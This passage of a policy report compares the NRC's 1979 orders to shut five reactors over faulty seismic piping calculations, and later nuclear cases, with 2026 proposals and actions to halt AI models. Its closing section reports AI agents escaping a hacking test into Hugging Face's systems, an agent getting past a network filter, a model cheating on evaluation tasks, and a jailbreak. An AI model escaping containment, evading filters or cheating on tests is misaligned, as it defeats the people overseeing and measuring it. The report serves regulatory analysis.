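| Point Beach 1 and 2 | Four cooling-water and service-water lines for radioactive waste systems | None | Complete |

An immediate action letter records steps that a licensee has agreed to take without a formal order. Salem 1 was already off line when the staff briefed the commissioners in June. Four reactors under construction (Salem 2, Forked River and two in Washington State) also had the problem, and their owners had to fix it before the plants could run.

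In June, NRC chairman Hendrie told Representative Dingell that about two dozen plants had used the method, half of them extensively. The October table lists only eight of the 25 reactors as extensive users and notes that the staff had at first wrongly included Maine Yankee among them. Four of the eight were under order, and the staff still had to decide whether the other four could run. By late June it had concluded that Brunswick 1 and 2 and Indian Point 3 could operate while their owners finished the reanalysis. Salem 1 could restart only once the staff was satisfied that it could also run safely during the reanalysis.

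At seven of the remaining reactors, the error affected the main coolant loop, where a break would drain the core. But apart from the additional lines at Cook, the designers had not used the faulty method on these plants' emergency systems, so one earthquake was less likely to both break a coolant pipe and disable the emergency cooling through the same error. The staff did not give this as a reason for letting the plants run, though it fits Denton's justification for the March orders.

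### Brunswick argues for running, then stops

Carolina Power and Light, which ran the two Brunswick reactors in North Carolina, admitted using the method and made a detailed case for continuing to operate. It first answered the bulletin on 24 April, the day the reply was due. By the time of its third letter, *Seismic Analysis of Safety-Related Piping* (1979), dated 21 May, its engineers had rerun 39 of the 171 computer analyses for the two units. They started with ten lines chosen for their size and function, then added other large safety lines and some that had shown high stresses in the original analysis.

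The utility reported that all 39 lines met their limits for the strongest design earthquake. For one of them, it had to use a different factor to convert the stress from the smaller earthquake. The error's effect on the results was unpredictable. The new calculations gave a higher earthquake stress for 17 lines, by as much as 52 percent, and a lower one for 22, in one case by half. The calculated stress in a one-inch line in the residual heat removal system came within 90 pounds per square inch of its limit of 27,000.

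Carolina Power and Light concluded that it could run both units without undue risk. It cited the margins in the original design, the site's low seismic activity, its checks that the plant matched the analysis, and a schedule for finishing the reruns by 21 July.

The weakness of this case was that it covered pipes but not supports, where the NRC expected the greatest differences. The utility had not yet evaluated the new loads on the supports. On 23 and 24 May the NRC staff telephoned with more questions. On 25 May the utility reported that six of about 100 supports reviewed on Unit 2's safety systems were inadequate, and that it was shutting down both units. The six were on high-pressure injection and safety relief valve lines, according to the NRC's *Problem in Reanalysis of Piping Stresses* (1979), an early notice based on the utility's telephone call.

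Unit 1 was at full power and nobody had reported a bad support there, but the utility shut it down because its design was the same. The NRC had reasoned similarly in March, when it drew conclusions about the other Stone and Webster plants from Beaver Valley. In a later letter with the same title, Carolina Power and Light counted ten cases of excessive support load on the first ten lines.

Brunswick had run for a month after its owner first answered the bulletin. Both units were back in operation by 28 June, though part of the reanalysis was unfinished.

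### The staff's reasons

Gilinsky asked the staff on 28 June whether it was applying one consistent standard to all the plants. Darrell Eisenhut, who led the briefing, thought so. He said that Brunswick and Indian Point 3 differed from the five in how they had used algebraic summation and in their original seismic analyses, but he did not explain how. Russell added that the staff had studied how the programs worked at these plants and which of their other assumptions were cautious. The staff had also used the old results to estimate what the stresses would be after reanalysis, and it published safety evaluations for both sites.

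If a plant had made only limited use of the faulty calculations, the staff let it keep running mostly because few pipes were affected. At Point Beach, for example, the four affected lines served radioactive waste equipment, had no role in a safe shutdown, and could be isolated. Russell admitted that the staff had lacked the manpower to review Point Beach in detail.

The staff also had better information by then. Herring, the seismic coordinator for operating reactors, could compare the reruns from many plants. In a memorandum of 15 June, *Engineering Branch Seismic Issues* (Herring, 1979), he reported that algebraic summation alone did not generally produce the "large widespread levels of nonconservatism originally suspected". He also wrote that deficiencies unrelated to the summation had affected the Stone and Webster results that led to the March orders.

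Herring's finding makes the March orders look less justified and the later restraint more justified. If other faults caused part of the overstress calculated at Beaver Valley, those results were weaker evidence about a plant such as Maine Yankee, which used the same program but did not necessarily have those faults. The staff could not have known this on 12 March and needed three months of reruns to find out.

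Even so, Eisenhut's answer to Gilinsky was only partly right. The staff wanted the same confidence at every reactor that the pipes would hold, but only some plants could run while their owners supplied the evidence. The five had to shut down first, while Brunswick and Indian Point 3 could run as they made their case. Eisenhut explained that if a plant was down or coming down, the staff required a justification before it restarted. A plant that happened to be off line therefore faced a stricter rule than an identical plant that was running.

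Four of the oldest reactors raised a harder question about consistency, because the staff had not ordered them to shut down for lack of an earthquake analysis. Shao told the commissioners that engineers had designed Yankee Rowe and LaCrosse without any specific provision for earthquakes. Big Rock Point and Dresden 1 followed the Uniform Building Code, which added a fixed force to the structure's other loads. The staff was reviewing these plants in its Systematic Evaluation Program, which covered eleven of the oldest in the country.

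Shao argued that power plants have a lot of inherent resistance to earthquakes because designers size pipes for high pressure and buildings for wind and tornadoes. He cited a conventional power plant in Nicaragua that was not designed for earthquakes but came through shaking of more than 0.2g with very little damage. Early results from the review partly supported him. The structures were generally adequate, and so was the piping if engineers analyzed it with more sophisticated methods, but supports needed checking case by case.

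If a plant with no earthquake design could safely wait for a multi-year review, physical danger alone does not easily explain why Maine Yankee had to shut down within 48 hours. The legal grounds were clearer, because the five licensees had committed to withstanding a particular earthquake and could no longer show that their plants would. The oldest plants had no such commitment. In this respect, the March orders enforced licence commitments and did not rank reactors by danger.

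### Anchor bolts, valve weights and missing supports

Three other bulletins that year dealt with pipes in earthquakes, and they give a better idea of which errors were common.

In early March, before the shutdown orders, the NRC had asked licensees to test the expansion bolts that hold pipe supports to concrete. Designers had assumed that the steel base plates were rigid, but some flexed, which increases the load on the bolts. Maine Yankee later corrected this fault on two supports. By June some licensees had found only small problems, such as misaligned bolts, while others had found extensive installation defects. In a few cases, workers looking for a bolt to test discovered that the whole support was missing. The second revision of the NRC's *IE Bulletin No. 79-02* (1979) named three plants, Trojan, Duane Arnold and Zimmer, with safety-related supports bolted to concrete block walls. Tests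 showed that bolts failed at significantly lower loads in block than in solid concrete.

The bulletin on valve weights followed up the mistake that had led Stone and Webster to recheck Beaver Valley's pipes. Of 65 licensed facilities that replied, 48 had the Velan swing check valves. Using the correct weights made very little difference. The staff reported one overstressed hanger and some minor adjustments. Eisenhut and Russell explained that the wrong weights had got into the calculations because some drawings showed estimates made before the valves existed, and because a buyer might accept a heavier stock valve than the designer had assumed. Velan's quality-assurance programme did not cover the weights.

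The differences between plants and their drawings mattered much more. By late June the staff had identified eleven operating reactors where these differences significantly affected the earthquake analysis. Workers had left supports out, put them in the wrong place or installed the wrong type. In one case the drawing showed a straight pipe, but the installed pipe had a bend that offset it by six feet over a thirteen-foot length. Several licensees had shut down reactors to correct such faults.

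These discoveries came largely from the reanalysis for algebraic summation, because engineers had to compare each computer model with the plant. Herring judged the deviations to be the greatest potential source of unsafe piping designs. He described two lesser sources:

- Some engineers had used a floor's response spectrum without widening its peaks. A building's natural frequency is uncertain, so its true peak may lie slightly to one side of the calculated one. If the engineer leaves the peak narrow, a pipe whose frequency falls just beside it appears to shake less than it might. The staff had found this at FitzPatrick.
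- Assumptions about how far supports flex could shift a pipe's natural frequency by 10 to 15 percent and move it to a different point on the spectrum. Herring did not think this required action yet.

On 2 July the NRC issued Bulletin 79-14. The NRC's *Seismic Analyses for As-Built Safety-Related Piping Systems* (1979) treated algebraic summation and inaccurate input as two separate ways for an earthquake analysis to understate the stress. Licensees had to check that their safety piping matched the analysis. The staff planned to limit the inspection to pipes more than two inches in diameter. The NRC revised the bulletin on 18 July and added to it in August with *Seismic Analysis for As-Built Safety-Related Piping Systems* (1979).

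During the algebraic-summation review, the owner of Pilgrim 1 found a number of snubbers that did not match the design. The plant's technical specifications, the part of its licence that sets operating limits, required a shutdown in that situation, so the NRC did not have to make a decision or issue an order. No comparable rule existed for a support that was in place and intact but might be too weak according to a corrected calculation, and officials had to use their judgement.

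In the 1980s, the contractor Parameter, Inc. reviewed the outcome of Bulletin 79-07. Its report, *Closeout of IE Bulletin 79-07*, recommended closing the matter for 111 of the 124 facilities then on the list and following up on the other 13. The NRC intended to make its final check under Bulletin 79-14, so the search for the summation error ended as part of the wider search for badly built piping.

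### The reactors like Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, fifteen days after the shutdown orders, Unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and part of its core melted. Babcock and Wilcox had supplied that reactor and similar ones at several other plants. Hart asked the NRC why it had shut all five Stone and Webster plants within days because of a possible earthquake, but had let some Babcock and Wilcox plants keep running after the accident.

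The NRC replied that it had perceived the risk at the five plants as "high or higher". It argued that a single earthquake could endanger them and that they failed to meet a fundamental design criterion. The agency knew of no single event that would endanger a Babcock and Wilcox plant in the same way, because the accident in Pennsylvania had required several actions in a particular sequence. It considered a repeat unlikely in the very short term.

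The NRC also listed the measures that made it confident the reactors could run for a few weeks. Operators had received bulletins and training on how to handle a loss of feedwater, the water supply to the steam generators. Licensees had lowered the pressure at which the reactor shuts itself down and raised the pressure at which the relief valve opens, so the valve was less likely to open. The NRC thought the backup feedwater supply was likely to start. Babcock and Wilcox had also submitted calculations that it said predicted the sequence at Three Mile Island and showed good cooling in several similar cases.

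The strongest part of this answer is that the two hazards differed in how quickly the risk could be reduced. An operator can learn a new procedure in days and a technician can change a valve setting in hours, and both reduce the risk immediately. No similarly quick fix could strengthen a pipe support that no one had identified. Hendrie made the same objection to the alternatives that Stone and Webster's witnesses proposed for the five plants.

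The argument about probability is weaker. A core had just melted at one of the Babcock and Wilcox reactors, whereas the strong earthquakes that threatened the five plants might be centuries apart. The NRC's estimates suggested that a design earthquake was unlikely in the few weeks it was considering. It used the short period as a reason to let the Babcock and Wilcox plants run, but it stopped the other five without estimating their earthquake risk over a similar period.

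Commissioner Peter Bradford had the answer note that he agreed the modifications were prudent and gave considerably more assurance, but had reserved his final judgement until the staff finished reviewing feedwater problems in these reactors. After that review, the staff's recommendations led to the temporary shutdown of all the other Babcock and Wilcox plants for further changes. The two cases therefore differed mostly in timing, since the NRC shut down the five plants before studying them and the Babcock and Wilcox plants afterward.

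A petition filed the day after the accident shows the limits of treating a faulty calculation as enough reason to shut down a reactor. William Lochstet of the Environmental Coalition on Nuclear Power asked the NRC to suspend the licence of every pressurized water reactor. Each licence depended on calculations showing that emergency cooling would prevent melting even if the largest coolant pipe broke. Fuel had now melted after a less severe event, so he argued that the calculations were invalid and the licences no longer had a basis.

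This resembles the NRC's own reasoning about the five plants, but Lochstet had not found an error in any calculation. An accident can turn out worse than predicted even when the calculations are correct, because people or equipment did something the analysts had not considered. His remedy would also have closed most of the country's nuclear plants. Denton (1979), in *Suspension of All Operating Licenses*, acknowledged the petition on 23 November, almost eight months later, and promised a decision within a reasonable time.

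### Cracked pipes in 1983

Four years after the Stone and Webster orders, the NRC again moved to shut five reactors because of their piping, this time after inspectors had found physical damage at similar plants.

The problem was intergranular stress corrosion cracking, in which cracks grow along the boundaries between the grains of stressed stainless steel. After inspectors found extensive cracking at Nine Mile Point 1, the NRC required ultrasonic or other examination of the large recirculation pipes at nine boiling water reactors that were about to refuel. In a second bulletin, the NRC reported cracking at five of the first seven plants examined. The Press (1983), a New Zealand newspaper, put the count at eleven of fifteen by mid-July 1983. It also reported that some pipes 50 centimetres across had cracks running all the way around them and halfway through the wall.

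The four commissioners then in office voted to shut five uninspected reactors within 30 days. Denton, still the director of reactor regulation, warned in The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel orders 5 A-reactors shut for faults in pipes* that unchecked corrosion could lead to a major leak and a meltdown.

The agency soon softened its position. Headlines from the Raleigh *News & Observer*, listed on the State Library of North Carolina's *N&O Index Card*, reported on 15 July that the NRC would shut Brunswick 2, one of the five reactors, for a check, and on 16 July that it had backed off. In mid-August, they reported that an official was considering a new order.

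The orders that finally took effect are dated 26 August. Denton lists the reactors as Browns Ferry 3, Brunswick 2, Dresden 3, Pilgrim 1 and Quad Cities 2. In early July their owners had planned to inspect them between August 1983 and January 1984, so the orders brought forward inspections that would have happened within about six months.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's order to the owner of Browns Ferry 3 was titled *IGSCC Inspection Order Confirming Shutdown*, which suggests that the owner had already agreed to shut the reactor down. The order for Brunswick 2 had the same title. By then the evidence came from inspections at 18 boiling water reactors.

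This was much better evidence than the staff had in March 1979. Nobody had looked inside the five reactors' pipes, but similar pipes in other reactors of the same type had been cracking at a known rate. If the five were like the fifteen plants in the July count, three or four of them probably had cracks. In 1979 the staff had only partial calculations from one plant and no rate to apply to the others. Yet the 1979 licensees had 48 hours, while in 1983 six weeks passed between the first report of a shutdown and the final orders.

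One reason may be that engineers can measure a crack and estimate how fast it will grow and how much sound metal will be left by the next inspection. In 1983 the staff let a licensee leave a crack unrepaired if the pipe kept the engineering code's safety factor after allowing for errors in the measured depth and for further growth. The staff had no such figures for the supports at Surry or FitzPatrick in March 1979. Even so, the NRC reported the pipe cracking to Congress as an abnormal occurrence, the same classification it had given to the SHOCK 2 error.

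### Davis-Besse, 2001–2002

At Davis-Besse, a Babcock and Wilcox reactor in Ohio, the NRC staff drafted a shutdown order but did not issue it. In early 2001, inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina had found cracks running partway around control rod nozzles, the tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. If such a crack goes all the way around, the pressure inside can eject the nozzle and open a hole in the vessel. In August the NRC asked the owners of the most susceptible reactors to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year.

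FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for its refuelling outage in the spring of 2002. The NRC staff drafted an order requiring the plant to shut down by 31 December 2001, but after negotiations they accepted 16 February 2002, 47 days later.

When workers examined the lid in March, they found a cavity beside one of the nozzles. Boric acid in the leaking coolant had eaten through more than six inches of carbon steel. Only the thin stainless steel lining still held the coolant in. Designers had added it to prevent corrosion, not to carry the pressure. The reactor stayed shut for two years.

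Two official reviews criticised the decision to wait. The NRC's Inspector General concluded in December 2002 that the staff had been influenced in large part by a wish to reduce the financial effect on FirstEnergy. He also found that the agency seemed to have an informal rule that it needed absolute proof a plant was unsafe before closing it. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, disputed these conclusions. In May 2004 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the staff had relied on guidance written for approving licence changes, which is a different kind of decision. It judged the staff's risk estimate flawed and too low, and noted that even this estimate was above the level the NRC generally accepted.

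If the Inspector General was right, the NRC had reversed its 1979 approach, which required licensees to prove that their plants were safe. The staff had stronger evidence in 2001, because inspectors had seen cracks in similar nozzles at other reactors of the same make. The NRC still let the plant run while its owner argued that the risk was small enough.

The order addressed the risk that nozzles might break off. None did, so the outcome does not show that the staff misjudged that risk. Instead, corrosion of the lid nearly breached the vessel, and the staff had not suspected anything like that much damage. The drafted order would probably have led workers to find the cavity about seven weeks earlier, just as the 1979 search for summation errors led engineers to discover that some supports had never been installed.

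## What the case shows about halting AI systems on test results

Writers on AI regulation often draw on the NRC, but none appears to have cited its orders of March 1979. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this writing, describes researchers who study the NRC's powers as a blueprint and the nuclear industry's incident reports as a model for reporting near misses. The logic of the orders resembles one idea in the review, "affirmative safety", under which a developer must show that its activities keep certain risks below thresholds fixed beforehand. The five licensees similarly had to show that their pipes met the code.

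Most of the proposals for regulating AI concern permission to start. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) suggested licensing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, and listed power generation among the industries already licensed. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) points to the NRC's two stages, a construction permit and then an operating licence. *Deployment Corrections* (2023) discusses stopping models already in use and mentions nuclear energy, but the emergency shutdowns it describes keep an existing failure from becoming a catastrophe, and nothing had failed at the five reactors in March 1979. The comparison between the 1979 orders and halts based on AI test results is therefore this report's own.

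### Who can stop a model on evidence of hazard

The European Commission has the most explicit powers. The EU's AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission's AI Office could not enforce those providers' duties until 2 August 2026.

Article 92 of the Act lets the European Commission evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to it. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), that access can include the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and whatever the provider's employees can reach. The NRC staff had much less access in March 1979. They could read Stone and Webster's code in Boston but could not take it away.

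*Article 93* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can ask for a risk to be reduced only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about an EU-wide risk. The article sets no separate test for withdrawal, though any request must be necessary and appropriate. As written, it would let the Commission ask for a model's withdrawal based on an evaluation, before the model had hurt anyone.

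The urgent route is narrower. Under the 2026 regulation, the Commission can keep a model off the market as an interim measure when there is a risk of serious damage, but only if it makes a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act. Denton similarly based his orders on the faulty summation's failure to meet an existing design criterion. The Commission therefore cannot use the interim measure against a dangerous model whose provider has complied with the Act.

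So far the Commission has only asked questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. In November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped their test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, as saying that enforcement always begins with such requests, though investigations can follow.

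Whether the Act covers a model still in testing is also unsettled. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during tests, but that they would apply once a model got out and affected the EU market. Some lawyers disagree, and Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. If the lawyers are right, the Commission cannot act on a bad test result until the provider releases the model.

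The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (October 2026). California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have laws on frontier models. Representative Lori Trahan's office wrote a *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill that would pre-empt such laws. The summary groups them under risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Such duties do not create a power to suspend a model, and the summary mentions no such power in any of the three laws.

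The remaining constraint is the developers' own promises. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that under the new policy the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Unlike a utility in 1979, which could dispute General Design Criterion 2 but not repeal it, a developer can drop its own promise. Competitive pressure is most likely to push it to do so when keeping the promise would put it at a disadvantage.

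### The halts of 2026

In June 2026 the federal government used export controls to stop two AI models. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to block every foreign national from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had launched three days earlier. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone.

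The government acted because of a jailbreak, a prompting method that gets around a model's safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had shown that it could make Fable 5 work as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic answered that the jailbreak was narrow and revealed minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, reports that Fable 5 became available again to everyone the next day, and Mythos 5 to about a hundred vetted American institutions.

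OpenAI's pauses followed real incidents. In July its agents broke out of a test of their hacking skills and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Hardwareluxx, an agent reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw, and Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August.

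OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. The Press Trust of India reported that it covered all other training, evaluation and tool use for OpenAI's most capable models. In both cases, something had already gone wrong outside the laboratory. The closest parallel at the NRC is its treatment of the Babcock and Wilcox reactors after Three Mile Island.

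Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. As in March 1979, the evidence was a test result and the harm was still hypothetical. But OpenAI made the decision itself, about a product that no customer was using yet, and could reverse it without anyone else's permission.

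On that last point the June letter is closer to the 1979 case, since a government stopped systems that people were using before any accident had been reported. But the government had much less evidence of the kind the NRC had in 1979. There was such evidence in the Astra case, but no regulator was involved.

### Feature by feature

The table compares the NRC's orders with these two halts and the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Trahan and her Republican colleague Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), posted on Trahan's website, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

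| Feature | NRC orders, 1979 | Commerce letter, June 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fixed in advance | Stress limits and design earthquake in each licence | None published | None published | Imminent risk of 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Agreed correct method | Absolute sum or SRSS | None; the parties disputed what the jailbreak showed | OpenAI's own tests | Methods the Secretary has published, if any |
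| Reproducible error | Yes, by rerunning the pipes or reading the code | Anthropic disputed it; evidence given orally | Not shown publicly | Developer sees the evidence at a hearing |
| Effective at once | Yes, cold shutdown in 48 hours | Yes | No order | Yes, on delivery |
| Burden on the operator | Yes, to restart | Settled by negotiation | OpenAI judged itself | Secretary must show adequate evidence |
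| Defined test for restart | Correct reanalysis, plus repairs | None published | None reported | Criteria stated in the order |

The June letter resembles the 1979 orders only in taking effect immediately. Maldonado complains that the government gave its evidence orally and ended the affair through private letters, so nobody outside the talks knows what triggered the halt or what satisfied the officials. Denton's orders were hard on the utilities, but the utilities knew what they had to calculate.

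The bill is much closer to the NRC's procedure. The Secretary would have to show at a hearing that "adequate evidence" supports the order, which is the test the NRC's staff must meet today when a licensee challenges an order's immediate effect. The developer could ask for that hearing within ten days and would get a decision within thirty. The developer would also have a chance to fix the problem before the Secretary issued even a provisional order, unless the Secretary found the danger too imminent to wait.

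The two systems differ most in what happens if nobody proves anything. In 1979 a plant stayed shut until its licensee had done the required work. Under the bill, a provisional order lapses after 45 days and a final one after 90, so a halt could last at most 135 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. FitzPatrick, Surry 1 and Beaver Valley all stayed shut longer than that without the NRC having to justify the shutdown again.

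A second bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown only after an incident, so it would not cover a case like that of 1979. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the incident must occur outside structured testing. The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but it is unclear whether the bill would cover even that breach, which began inside a test of an unreleased model.

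Neither bill was law at the start of December 2026. The Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte. Democrats will take control of both houses in January, but Crowell & Moring expects divided government to keep the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

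### A number that depends on the method

AI testing differs most from the 1979 case on the second row of the table, an agreed correct method. In June 2026 METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. The result was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

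Counting cheated attempts as failures gives the shortest horizon, and counting them as successes gives the longest, which is at least 23 times as long. If a regulator had set a limit of 40 hours (an invented figure), GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed under one scoring rule and failed under the other two, just as the invented pipe support earlier in this report passed under algebraic summation and failed under SRSS.

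The engineers of 1979 could settle which rule was right, but scoring a model that cheats has no single right answer. Cheating doesn't show whether the model can do the task, though a regulator might well want to know that it cheats. METR did not regard the June figures as robust. It had also warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, which casts doubt on two of the three figures however one scores the cheating.

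In 1979 an invalid calculation was enough reason to keep a plant shut, because the licensee could replace it with a valid one. If a regulator applied the same rule to an AI model whose measurement is in dispute, the developer would bear a burden of proof that nobody yet knows how to meet, and the halt might never end. AI models are currently more like the oldest reactors running in 1979, which had no proper earthquake analysis and which the NRC allowed to keep operating while it studied them.

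*MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of a regulatory plan from OpenAI, found that the plan described how it would override state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessing bodies on which everything else depended. The FRONTIER Act has a milder version of this problem. The Secretary must apply published methods before making a full finding, but only if such methods exist.

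### Arguments for and against a power to halt

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for such a power in an essay published days before the June letter. As Rozenshtein quotes him, the government should be able to block a frontier model that presents unacceptable risks "in light of third-party assessment", with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. ControlAI, a campaign group, goes further, proposing an AI Safety Board that could order models shut down.

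Virkkunen may have made the better argument, though she was explaining her questions to the companies, not asking for new powers. She told reporters that developers sometimes do not know what their agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. A developer cannot stop a model over a hazard it doesn't know about, and even if it does know, it has a commercial reason to wait. Davis-Besse showed the danger of a regulator giving weight to that reason.

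Even people who want a power to halt AI systems disagree about how fast it should work. In October Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge to suspend a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Other safety advocates were angrier. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they complained the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The 1979 case supports the complaint to a degree. Denton signed his orders five days after the staff found the error, and if he had needed a judge to rule first, the reactors could have kept running while lawyers argued about the computer programs used to analyze the piping.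 But a judge might also have questioned the order to shut down Maine Yankee.

Critics of halting powers are mostly responding to the June letter. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, dislikes the drug regulator's approval process but argued in July that even that process has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks. It said the White House's ad hoc reviews offered neither due process nor predictable outcomes. Rozenshtein thought the letter's legal basis plausible, but he said the letter lacked standards and noted that it came amid a feud between Anthropic and the Pentagon. He also doubted that using a model over the internet counts as an export.

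These are objections to a halt without rules, and the NRC's 1979 procedure would have met most of them. Maldonado's objections are more fundamental. She thinks buyers will hesitate to build a model into critical work if Washington can switch it off overnight, and that foreign customers will turn to Chinese models whose weights anyone can download and no American official can recall. She would have had the government disclose the jailbreak in confidence, set a deadline for fixing it, and escalate only if that failed. Maine Yankee is a good example in her favour, but at Surry her approach would have meant running the reactor with some supports that turned out to be too weak.

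Her strongest point is that before officials restrict a model, they should have to show that its capability isn't already available elsewhere. This problem doesn't arise with reactors. When Maine Yankee stopped, oil-fired stations replaced its output, and they carried no risk of a meltdown. But if other models could have found the same software flaws, as Anthropic claimed, an attacker could switch to one of them, and the June halt added little safety.

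That argument applies to what people do with a model, and it is weaker when the danger comes from the model's own conduct. If an agent breaks into other companies' systems without being asked to, stopping the agent removes that danger, much as cold shutdown did at Surry. Shelving a release is not enough, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI. The halt also has to cover internal use, which the FRONTIER Act would allow and the EU's AI Act may not.
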